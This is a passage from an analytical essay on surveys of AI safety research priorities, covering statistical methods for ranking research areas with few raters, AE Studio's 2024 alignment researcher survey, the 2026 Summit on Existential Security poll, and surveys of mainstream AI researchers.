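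Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of agents, so its averages move less, to 4.41 and 4.01, which multiply to a score of 17.7. Latent capabilities, with sixteen raters, scores 4.26 × 4.11 = 17.5, so both topics now rank above emergence.

| Area | Raters | Published | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns | 3/4 | 21.25 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 3 | 20.22 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 15.2 |
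| Evaluations of deception and scheming | 4 | 20.19 | 18.7 | 16.7 | 15.6 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 9 | 19.70 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 16.6 |
| Latent capabilities | 16 | 18.59 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| Evaluation methodology | 14/15 | 17.40 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 16.0 |

Emergence stays first with k = 1, but agent oversight passes it at k = 2. With k = 8, latent capabilities rank first and emergence drops to fifth. The analyst chooses k, so an analyst who favours one agenda could pick a value that ranks it higher.

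A less arbitrary way to set k is to estimate its best value, which is roughly the variance of raters' answers within an area divided by the true variance between areas. The survey's published variances cover only the most and least divisive areas, but they suggest that the variance within an area is typically about 1. The 76 mean importance ratings have a variance of about 0.43. With so few raters, chance alone would produce about 0.18 of that, which leaves 0.25 for real differences between areas and gives a k of about 4.

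The same calculation for tractability gives a k of around 20, because the means have a variance of only 0.24 and chance would account for about 0.19 of it. This estimate is sensitive to the variance within areas, and would be about 9 if that variance were typically 0.8. Either way, much of the spread in the tractability averages could be noise. Using a k of 4 for importance and 20 for tractability gives agent oversight 16.5, latent capabilities 16.4 and emergence 15.8, the same order as when k is 4 for both.

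The correction also raises scores at the bottom of the list. Research on optimisation and loss landscapes, with three raters, rises from 4.67 to 9.2 when k is 4, while control theory, with ten or eleven, rises only from 8.04 to 9.4. In the published table, the optimisation research scores far below control theory, but there is little evidence for such a large gap.

Pulling every area towards the same average is an assumption. Evaluations for chemical and biological weapons could arguably move towards other evaluations of dangerous capabilities instead, which also scored highly. With k = 4 and the category's own averages as the target, their score would be 20.0 instead of 16.2. But if the few people who rated that category happened to be generous, this version would not correct for it.

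No ranking formula can make up for having too few raters. In a CHNRI exercise on newborn health, 91 people scored 205 research ideas. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, drew 1,000 random samples of the scorers at each sample size and compared each sample's top 20 with the full group's. Samples of 15 people typically matched 12 of the full group's 20 ideas, compared with about two by chance. The overlap rose to 15 ideas with 55 scorers and then barely improved. Only one area in the AI survey had more than 15 raters for both questions, so repeating the survey could easily change much of its top 20. The comparison is loose, because the health exercise used different questions and far more ideas.

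### Different raters, different standards

Some people give high marks to nearly everything. Researchers who study peer review call such habits miscalibration. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) looks for miscalibration among people who judged the quality of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a large AI conference.

Such habits hardly affect the order when everyone rates the whole list, but the respondents to O'Brien and colleagues chose their own categories.

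One group of scorers can give much higher scores than another. In the newborn health exercise, Yoshida and colleagues found a median total score of 72 out of 100 among scorers in low- and middle-income countries and 57 among those in high-income countries. If one group had scored vaccines and the other surgery, vaccines could have ranked higher only because of who scored them.

A much smaller gap could change the order of the AI list. If the people who rated multi-agent research were half a point more generous than everyone else on both questions, correcting for that would move its six areas from between 7th and 18th place to between 28th and 47th. There is no evidence that they were more generous, but the published averages can't rule it out.

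Statisticians handle this by estimating a separate effect for each rater:

rating = quality of the area + leniency of the rater + noise

When raters score some of the same areas, their generosity can be separated from the quality of the areas. Suppose Ana gives agent monitoring a 4 and debate a 3, while Ben gives agent monitoring a 5 and multi-agent security a 5. Ben is one point more generous on the area they share. Subtracting that point from his other rating puts multi-agent security at 4, still above debate. With hundreds of ratings, a computer does this for everyone at once, and the noise partly averages out. If Ana and Ben had no area in common, and no chain of other raters linked them, there would be no way to tell whether Ben was generous or his areas were better.

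More elaborate versions let raters differ in how widely they spread their marks. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates each reviewer's score by multiplying the paper's true quality by one number specific to that reviewer and adding another. One simple correction in that study subtracts a reviewer's average score from each of their scores and divides by the standard deviation. That makes sense when the organisers assign papers at random. It would be a mistake in a survey where people choose their categories, because if someone rated only excellent areas, the correction would remove the areas' high quality along with the rater's leniency.

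An ordered-probit model could address several of these problems together. It treats each answer as a band on a hidden continuous scale and estimates where the bands begin and end, so it doesn't assume that the steps between answers are equal. Treating the answers as ordinary numbers can cause serious errors, even putting two averages in the wrong order. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, explain how these errors arise and recommend ordered-probit models instead. An analyst can also add rater effects to the model and pull estimates for areas with few answers towards the average. But this requires each person's answers, and the survey's published tables give only totals by area.

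Designing the overlap in advance would be better still. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) includes a result on which assignments of reviewers to papers suit this kind of correction. A new survey of research areas could ask everyone to rate the same five well-known areas, then their own categories, and then one category chosen at random. The drawback is that people would sometimes judge work they know less well.

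Rater effects can't remove favouritism towards particular agendas. If interpretability researchers are strict in general but generous towards interpretability, a single leniency figure per person won't correct for this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents for their areas of expertise and including the answers in the analysis. That would at least allow a comparison between the ratings an agenda gets from people who work on it and from people in neighbouring areas.

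The same difficulty affects *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. But they all saw the full list when they picked their top three concerns. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth in those picks and 20th by severity. The study suggests that risks outside people's expertise may be more salient, or that people may care about things the severity scale leaves out. Differences in standards between the groups of raters could also have contributed.

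### Giving some people more weight

Giving every respondent equal weight is simple, hard to manipulate and easy to defend. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), it also avoids the uncertainty of estimating weights. But it means a newcomer's guess counts as much as the judgement of someone who has spent ten years on the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues used unweighted averages, as did the February 2026 summit survey for its questions about resources. Ratings have equal weight only within an area, because some areas received more ratings than others. Emergence received three importance ratings, so each counted for a third of the area's average, while each of the sixteen for latent capabilities counted for a sixteenth.

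Letting people choose which categories to rate is a crude way to weight answers by declared expertise, with a weight of one for the categories they choose and zero for the rest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did this for its severity ratings, and included only people with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions.

Counting only ratings from people who say they know an agenda keeps out uninformed answers. But people who have spent their careers on an agenda usually believe in it, and may also have grants that depend on it. Confidence is also a doubtful guide to knowledge, so a finer scale of self-rated expertise might mostly give more weight to confident people.

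Colleagues could judge each other's expertise instead. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) tests a model in which judges rate experts' competence, and those ratings set the weight of each expert's vote. These weights were less accurate than the ideal ones but often came close. However, the votes in the test had right answers. In a small field where people share employers and funders, such ratings could end up measuring reputation.

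**Performance on test questions.** Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tries to measure expertise directly. The organisers ask "seed" questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. The experts reply with ranges, and the organisers score two things:

- calibration: how often the truth falls where the expert said it would. About 18 of 20 true values should fall inside an expert's 90% ranges.
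- information: how narrow the ranges are. Someone who always says "between zero and a billion" may be well calibrated but is no help.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight.

The method has a decent record. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes 45 comparisons. The method beat equal weights in 44 of them, and beat both equal weights and reliance on the single best expert in 27. But the comparisons used the method's own scoring formula, which may have favoured it. In another experiment, teachers at a technical college outscored their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge, so seed questions need to be close to the real subject.

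More recent simulations have had mixed results. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts and 20 seed questions, then checked the combined judgement on new questions. Optimising the threshold gave one or two experts nearly all the weight, and the result was little or no better than equal weighting. Without that optimisation, the weighted judgements had 13% to 19% less error than equal weighting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites an estimate that ten seed questions are too few to show whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.

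No survey of AI safety priorities seems to have used the method. Seed questions could cover the near future, such as how well next spring's models will do on a particular test, or experiments whose results are not yet public. It is much less clear that someone who answers these well also knows whether debate or control will prevent more harm. Nobody can yet check judgements about which agenda will prevent more harm, and the method was built for quantities with true values. It would still be worth trying as a side analysis, because if good and poor forecasters ranked the agendas alike, the choice of weights would hardly matter.

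Pollsters often weight responses so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose eight academics rate a research area 3.5 on average and two industry researchers rate it 4.5. The plain average is 3.7. If the field is half academic and half industry, the weighted average is 4.0.

The two industry researchers' answers now carry half the total weight, so the ten answers are only about as reliable as 6.4 equally weighted ones. With three or four raters per area, the method would be close to useless. The method also assumes that the researchers who answered resemble those in their group who did not.

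The larger obstacle is deciding which population to match. No agreed list of AI safety researchers exists, and a list of all AI researchers would give most of the weight to people who have never worked on safety. O'Brien and colleagues didn't know every respondent's background and did no reweighting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* leaves reweighting for future work.

The share of respondents from each group can affect the ranking, though. In the newborn health exercise, the top 20 from scorers in richer countries had only eight ideas in common with the top 20 from scorers in poorer countries. A survey with enough respondents could publish the groups' rankings side by side instead of choosing a single population.

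### Medians and disagreement

The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint between the two middle ones. It depends only on the order of the answers, so it suits ordinal scales better than the mean does, and one extreme rater can't move it far.

On a five-point scale, however, medians produce many ties. Judging by the reconstructed answers, latent capabilities and evaluation methodology each have medians of 4 and 4, so they tie despite promise scores of 18.59 and 17.40. Agent oversight and multi-agent security also tie, each with medians of 5 and 4. Means are more useful for building a long ranking, and medians are a good check on whether a small difference between means deserves attention.

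Neither the mean nor the median shows how much raters disagree. For example, raters split sharply on the tractability of verifiable and robust AI architectures, but the median rating is 3.5.

There are several ways to report the split. CHNRI exercises often give the share of scorers who chose the most common answer, averaged over all the questions about an idea. This share can be misleading for a single question. It is 42% for the tractability of verifiable architectures and only slightly higher, 50%, for the importance of latent capabilities, although scorers disagreed far less about the latter. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* uses a measure based on entropy, which takes every answer into account. It gives a clearer difference, 0.24 and 0.41, but ignores how far apart the answers are. Variance includes those distances and separates the two areas most sharply,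 at 2.97 and 0.38, but it assumes equal steps on the scale, an assumption that critics of averaging reject.

Another option is to define consensus in advance. For its ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be equal to it. The importance ratings for latent capabilities would narrowly fail this test because respondents were split between "agree" and "strongly agree". That seems harsh, since nearly all of them supported the area.

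Confidence intervals are useful for large groups but can give odd results for small ones. When all three ratings for the importance of emergence are identical, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. For the importance of agent oversight, it gives an interval of 4.1 to 5.2, which extends past the top of the scale.

With so few raters, printing the answers themselves would be simplest. A row of five counts for each question takes little more space than a mean and a variance, and it would let readers see the split over verifiable architectures and try their own scoring rules.

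## Polls of alignment researchers and of the field's leaders

O'Brien and colleagues had to compare ratings from different people, because each specialist rated only part of a long list. Two other polls gave every respondent the same short list. In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers on how promising they found several kinds of technical work. Evaluations and interpretability ranked highest. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees which sub-fields most needed more resources. Attendees could choose up to three, but only 15% chose technical AI safety research.

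The field's leaders and its researchers were answering very different questions, so their results are compatible, even though they make it look as if the leaders had lost faith in the work that the researchers liked best.

### AE Studio's survey of 2024

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through an open post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the risks of AI. In *Survey for alignment researchers!* (February 2024), the company promised to give $40 to a safety organisation for each alignment researcher who completed the form. When a reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted, the company replied that it would encourage anyone "associated with alignment" to take part, and that the form had places to describe one's experience.

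Berg and colleagues wanted a broad picture of the community, so the form also covered personality, moral values and attitudes to risk. In the last part, respondents gave their opinions about alignment research on five-point scales, then predicted how the community as a whole would answer the same items.

The scale for kinds of research ran from "very unpromising" to "very promising". AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* converts the answers to points, from −2 to +2, and adds them up, giving each kind of research one total for its actual popularity and another for its predicted popularity.

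The list consisted of a few broad groups from an index of research agendas that other researchers had posted on LessWrong. Respondents favoured them in this order:

| Place | Kind of research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding existing models | Evaluations, interpretability |
| 2 | Changing how models behave, mainly through training | Eliminating deception, fine-tuning and editing models, making goals robust |
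| 3 | Having AI do the alignment work | "Superalignment", OpenAI's plan to use AI systems to align more powerful ones |
| 4 | Theory | Provably safe architectures, corrigibility (designing systems that accept correction) |

Evaluations and interpretability were in the same group, so the ranking doesn't show which of them respondents preferred. The difference could be large. When O'Brien and colleagues asked about narrower areas a year later, tests for hidden capabilities came 6th and feature and circuit analysis came 60th. Control research had no obvious place on the list, and a supporter could have counted it under either of the middle two groups.

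"Promising" is a vague word as well. It combines importance and tractability, which O'Brien and colleagues asked about separately.

A representative of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, commented on AE Studio's published results that applicants for the programme's summer 2024 round, and mentors interested in taking part, had also put understanding existing models first and theory last. This is some evidence that the order wasn't peculiar to people who saw a LessWrong post. It isn't fully independent evidence, because 26 of AE Studio's respondents chose MATS to receive their donation, and some of them had probably taken part in the programme. Applicants were also describing what they would like to work on, which depends on their skills and on the available mentors.

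### Predictions, and doubts about the field

Respondents predicted the community's order of preference well. Berg and colleagues found this impressive, partly because the same people misjudged several of their colleagues' other opinions. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but they thought most of their colleagues did. They also thought the community would see progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment research, but most respondents rejected that view.

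Private support for theory is unlikely to explain its last place, because the predictions were accurate. If many researchers had thought well of theory but assumed that they were alone, their own ratings would have been much higher than their predictions.

Agreement about the order is weaker evidence that the order is right, because people who read the same forum and apply to the same funders learn what their colleagues favour and may come to favour it themselves. Several respondents seem to have worried about this. In written comments, they described the community as small, insular and too easily influenced by a few prominent thinkers, and complained that it had no objective measures of a project's impact. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise the comments because they had strong views of their own on these questions.

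Respondents had much less confidence in the field as a whole. They generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches. AE Studio later restated the first result in an open letter, writing that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it had surveyed believed that today's methods would solve the core problem in time. The survey was open to anyone associated with alignment, so "top" seems to overstate the respondents' standing.

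Despite their gloom, respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be. These views are consistent, because someone can expect significant progress and still doubt that it will be enough.

### Have researchers settled on a local optimum?

Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, tangible, easy to measure and prestigious. They call these agendas "something of a local optimum", meaning a solution that is better than similar ones but worse than some very different one. On this view, researchers keep improving their evaluations and interpretability methods when they should be looking for something quite different.

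AE Studio has an interest in this conclusion. Berg and colleagues say openly that the company pursues neglected approaches and that these would probably all belong in the unpopular theory group. AE Studio also advertises jobs working on "promising, but neglected, alignment problems". This doesn't make the argument wrong, and Berg and colleagues sensibly warn that the ranking is no reason for everyone to abandon theory for interpretability. But the survey supports the local-optimum reading less than they suggest.

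The polls included no question about why respondents found a kind of research promising. Researchers may well like evaluations because they can measure progress. That is also a good reason to fund evaluations, since a brilliant neglected idea is hard to tell from a dead end if neither produces anything measurable.

Respondents' doubts about the field also don't show which agendas they would rank first. For example, a respondent might think that evaluations and interpretability together have a 10% chance of solving the main problems, and that an unexplored approach has a 2% chance. That person would say the field was not on track but still rank evaluations and interpretability first.

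The view that existing agendas leave gaps is better evidence for AE Studio's position. Early progress in a neglected area tends to be easy, so it may be worth trying many approaches that each have a 2% chance of success. But this is a reason to test a range of neglected ideas and drop most of them, not to favor any particular one. The company could also have reached the same conclusion if theory had ranked first, by citing its popularity as a reason to fund it.

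One of the survey's minor findings is slight evidence against the idea that a taste for quick results explains the ranking. Berg and colleagues measured how far respondents preferred a smaller sum of money soon to a larger sum later. The more impatient respondents were slightly keener on theory (r = 0.19, p = 0.03), even though theory tends to produce results slowly. Berg and colleagues suggest that people who care less about the future may feel less urgency about alignment and so have more patience with theory. But the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in support for theory, and the team looked at many relationships in the data, so it could easily be chance.

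Google DeepMind has given sparse autoencoders lower priority, and feature analysis scored low in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. These findings partly support the suspicion about interpretability, but the specialists in that survey also rated most safety theory low. Researchers may have been pursuing the wrong agendas, but that wouldn't mean AE Studio is right about which ones are most promising.

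### Who filled in the form

About 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more.

AE Studio donated $40 each only for respondents who were alignment researchers with funding for their work, so its total of $3,720 corresponds to 93 people. Of these, 37 directed the donation to AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people new to the field work on research projects. Williams came across the survey in the camp's Slack channel when the camp's funding was in doubt, and filled it in largely for the $40, despite being unsure of qualifying as an alignment researcher. The survey team replied that only seven of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that others may have chosen it because it had publicly asked for money.

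Using AE Studio's online tool, Williams found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

Another commenter had given up halfway through the form, finding it long and too full of compulsory, uninteresting questions. The commenter expected busy, senior researchers to have done the same, leaving a sample of junior people with more time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed the organisations where they worked, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. It added that a $40 donation for 15 minutes' work came to $160 an hour.

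The figures on funding and experience are fair evidence against the suggestion that most respondents were amateurs. The list of employers is less informative, since it includes any organisation with at least one respondent. A $40 donation might also do little to persuade a busy laboratory head to take part.

Berg and colleagues report that their main results held when they excluded less involved respondents. Readers can check this with the anonymised answers in the repository *alignment survey dashboard*. They could, for instance, see whether the twenty or so people who led organisations ranked the four kinds of research in the same order. But filtering the answers cannot recover the opinions of people who closed the form.

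The survey is also nearly three years old. Respondents answered in early 2024, before reasoning models and AI agents were in wide use, and most of them thought AGI was more than five years away. Their order of preference may have changed since then.

### Earlier polls about risk

Some earlier polls of the same community were about dangers, not research priorities. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance how likely different routes to an AI catastrophe were.

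Rob Bensinger's 2021 poll, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, came closer to the subject of research priorities. Bensinger sent it directly to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and to people who had recently left OpenAI, among others. Respondents estimated the existential risk from too little technical safety research and, in a separate question, the risk from AI systems that don't do what their developers intended. Someone who thought misalignment would stay dangerous even after an enormous research effort could give a lower answer to the first question. The gap between the two answers roughly measures the danger that the respondent thought more technical research would not remove.

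### The summit poll of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees about the level of risk, the arrival of AGI and the use of resources. The results cover the 59 people who agreed to have their answers shared publicly, which the organisers acknowledge adds another layer of selection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the published report, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.

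Attendees' median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee gave this a 50% chance of existing by 2033.

In the main question about resources, respondents used the scale from −2 to +2 to rate whether several risks and fields should get more or less "on the current margin". The table gives the mean for three categories and the total of 59 people's scores that would produce each mean.

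| Category | Mean | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 | +46 |
| Better futures | +0.51 | +30 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | −8 |

Forty-three of the 59 attendees wanted more or much more spent on preventing AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals of their own gain control. Better futures work is about how to make the long-term future go well, beyond avoiding catastrophe.

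None of these categories is a research agenda, but the score for misaligned takeover comes closest to showing how attendees rated technical safety research, since interpretability, control and scalable oversight are all largely attempts to prevent that outcome. The published report calls the negative score perhaps the most surprising result for such an audience. The result is fragile, because the mean would have been zero if four attendees had answered "more" instead of "less". For AI-enabled takeover, 23 people would have had to switch from "more" to "less" to bring the mean down to zero.

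The negative score came almost entirely from attendees who expected AGI later. On average, those who gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so the early group had at most 29 members, which makes both averages uncertain.

People who expect AGI soon may think there is little time left to solve alignment and that slower kinds of work won't help. Those who expect it later may feel that AI companies will work on alignment anyway and that smaller fields could use the money better. People who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was weak (−0.25).

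One attendee wanted the community to spend fewer resources on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas they might be the source of an authoritarian takeover. Another wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development and would have scored it "much more".

### Choosing up to three sub-fields

The organisers also presented a list of 14 sub-fields and asked which were the most important ones to receive significantly more resources. Of the 58 attendees who answered, about nine picked technical AI safety research, which put it 10th. The leading choices were:

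- advocacy
- policy and governance
- corporate advocacy
- relations between China and the United States

All four involve influencing institutions. Attendees had three picks each among 14 sub-fields, so an average sub-field could get at most 21% of attendees. The 15% for technical research is below average, but it doesn't mean attendees rejected it outright.

How the organisers divided the list may also have affected the results. Technical research was one option covering everything from interpretability to theory, while institutional work had at least four. Someone who cared mainly about institutions could use all three picks on them. But dividing a popular cause also splits its supporters' votes, and each of these four options still ranked above technical research. The preference for institutional work therefore looks real, though its strength is hard to judge.

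Attendees' comments suggest that many were thinking about what technical work alone can't do. One chose sub-fields that would prepare society to respond well if an AI system caused a serious but survivable crisis. Another ranked US-China relations highly and wanted to recruit experienced people who could start organisations. This attendee thought most existing AI safety fellowships served as internship programmes for the AI companies, which they considered fine but not enough.

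The memos that attendees wrote for the summit had similar themes. Attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money, and that current evaluation practices were necessary but insufficient without independent oversight. An attendee who held the second view could value evaluations highly and still see governance as what limited them.

Attendees disagreed about having AI do alignment research, which AE Studio's respondents had ranked third of four. In their memos, some treated it as a workable strategy, while others questioned whether it was anything more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

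### The argument over the results

Soon after the organisers published the results, a critic objected to their describing the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the field. The critic thought the organisers had heavily selected attendees for agreement with a set of views common in effective altruism and at two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. Several widely read memos by high-status members of this community had also promoted work on AI-enabled takeover, and the organisers had featured them prominently on the reading list. The critic saw this as an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who lean towards an idea, have them read memos in its favour, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree.

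One of the organisers replied that the agenda and some of the most popular memos did emphasise AI-enabled takeover, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organiser said they soon began ordering the memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of AI that does what its owners want received many votes, while some that the organisers had highlighted at the start received fewer. The organiser added that many attendees would have thought about these questions beforehand, and had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda.

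The votes are weak evidence against an echo chamber, because people in one would vote for those memos too. The point about timing is better, although the organiser admitted not having the full data. Anyone with the dates of the answers and the memos could check it. If people who answered before the memos circulated scored AI-enabled takeover about as highly as those who answered afterwards, the memos can't have had much effect.

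The organiser largely accepted the point about invitations, saying that it was fair for an event about existential risk. A second commenter thought this missed the objection, since several other groups care about existential risk and see it differently. The examples were:

- people around MIRI
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine learning researchers
- researchers who study interactions between AI systems and the social side of safety
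- people around Anthropic, who tend to be more comfortable with racing to build advanced AI

An attendee judged that about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented. The original critic guessed that the invited circle accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. If that is right, 73% support among attendees could mean anything from 22% to 92% support in the whole field.

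The second commenter was more worried about the word "leaders". Only a few people in each group shape its thinking, and an average over a gathering of this size combines their opinions with those of many less influential people. The commenter suggested that a better test of the summit's breadth would be whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, and expected the summit to get a middling score.

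Another reader distrusted anonymous experts altogether. Brazilek and colleagues took a different approach in their July 2026 polls by naming several panellists, including David Manheim of the research organisation ALTER and Jeff Sebo of New York University. Readers can then judge whose opinions they are getting, though named experts may be less candid. They also opened the same polls to the public to compare the two sets of answers.

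The original critic was not surprised by the negative score for misaligned takeover, because attendees could have read the question as being about either dollars or shares of the budget. Suppose an attendee wants the community's budget to grow from $100 million to $150 million, and the part for misaligned takeover to grow from $50 million to $60 million. The right answer is "more" if the attendee is thinking in dollars, but "less" if they are thinking in shares, because misaligned takeover falls from 50% to 40% of the budget.

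So the score of −0.14 doesn't show that attendees wanted to cut spending on misaligned AI, and some may have wanted to increase it. The ambiguity matters less for the gap of 0.92 between the two kinds of takeover, because the same people rated both and presumably read the question the same way each time. However they read it, most thought AI-enabled takeover should gain relative to misaligned takeover. The organisers could remove the ambiguity next time by asking attendees how they would divide an extra $10 million, and then how they would divide the existing budget.

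### How both polls can be right

Both polls use a scale from −2 to +2, but the scores mean different things. In AE Studio's survey, +2 meant that a kind of research was very promising. At the summit, it meant that a risk or field should get much more than it already had. Someone who considers interpretability the most promising technical agenda, but thinks AI companies already fund it well, could give it +2 on AE Studio's scale and 0 or −1 on the summit's.

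The polls also offered different choices. AE Studio listed only technical research directions, so respondents couldn't say that governance was more promising than evaluations. Many might have said so. Berg and colleagues report that more than 60% of them supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and a pause requires political action. Summit attendees couldn't say whether they preferred evaluations to control, because their poll grouped all technical research into one option.

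The two polls also had different kinds of respondents. Most of AE Studio's were young researchers who had volunteered through a forum, while the summit's organisers had invited people they considered leaders. People who run experiments may notice which methods work, while those who hire, raise money and talk to governments may notice what the field lacks. The two years between the polls could also have changed the answers to the summit's question, even if opinions of the research stayed the same, because a field needs extra money less once it has grown.

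Separating these explanations would require asking the same people both questions, with technical agendas and policy work on one list. Until then, the polls are useful for different decisions. The summit poll can help a donor choose between technical research and advocacy, although its results may reflect who was invited. It doesn't show which technical agenda to fund. For that, a donor would have to rely on AE Studio's four broad groups from 2024 or the more detailed ratings that O'Brien and colleagues collected a year later.

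## What AI researchers outside the safety field say

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, but several surveys have asked for their opinions on it. In the largest, conducted in October 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more. None of the surveys in this section asked respondents to choose between interpretability, control, evaluations and theory, so the results are little help to a funder who has already decided to support safety.

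### Should society prioritise safety research more?

The research organisation AI Impacts asked authors at leading AI conferences this question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results for all three years.

Respondents first read a definition of "AI safety research" as any AI-related research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems, not at making them more capable. The definition excluded any risk reduction that greater capability would bring anyway. Respondents then said how much society should prioritise this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more".

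| Year | People who answered | Wanted a higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is about twice what chance could easily produce with samples of this size. The further two-point rise by 2023 could be noise. The benchmark may also have moved, because respondents compared their ideal with the priority safety research had at the time. If that priority rose between surveys, someone who answered "more" each time was asking for a higher priority in the later survey.

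For the 2023 edition, the team wrote to people who had published at any of six leading venues the year before. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied, and a random subset of respondents saw the question about safety research. The team kept the invitation vague about the topic and offered $50 so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be the only ones to reply. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so this seems to have been mostly a survey of people outside the safety field. No later edition seems to have appeared, so the newest answers are about three years old.

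Three in ten respondents thought the priority given to AI safety research was about right or too high. Press coverage has overstated the result. TIME wrote in its profile of Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, that AI researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

In 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from NeurIPS and ICML to a similar survey, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues cite its results on the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task: the median respondent gave a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 2% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys. These forecasts don't show how much safety research respondents want, since someone who gives extinction a 2% chance could want far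 more or none.

### Support for work on a particular problem

AI Impacts came closest to asking about a single agenda when its surveys summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He warned that a highly capable system may follow its instructions exactly and still produce something nobody wanted, which is roughly the problem alignment researchers work on.

In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than the others.

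Support for safety research in general therefore doesn't imply that alignment should come first. But the two questions used different comparisons, so a respondent could want twice as much alignment research as now and still consider it no more valuable than, say, making medical AI more accurate.

In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. A funder could take this as a reason to spend more on interpretability, because the problem will still need solving, or as a sign that the money would achieve little. To choose between these readings, the funder would need to know how much respondents thought extra money would help.

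### Familiarity with safety concepts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field examined whether people who know more about safety research are also more worried. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
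|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field's summary gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

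Scalable oversight is the only research agenda on the list, and most respondents knew little or nothing about it beyond the name. If a survey asked them to rank it against control or theory, many would be guessing.

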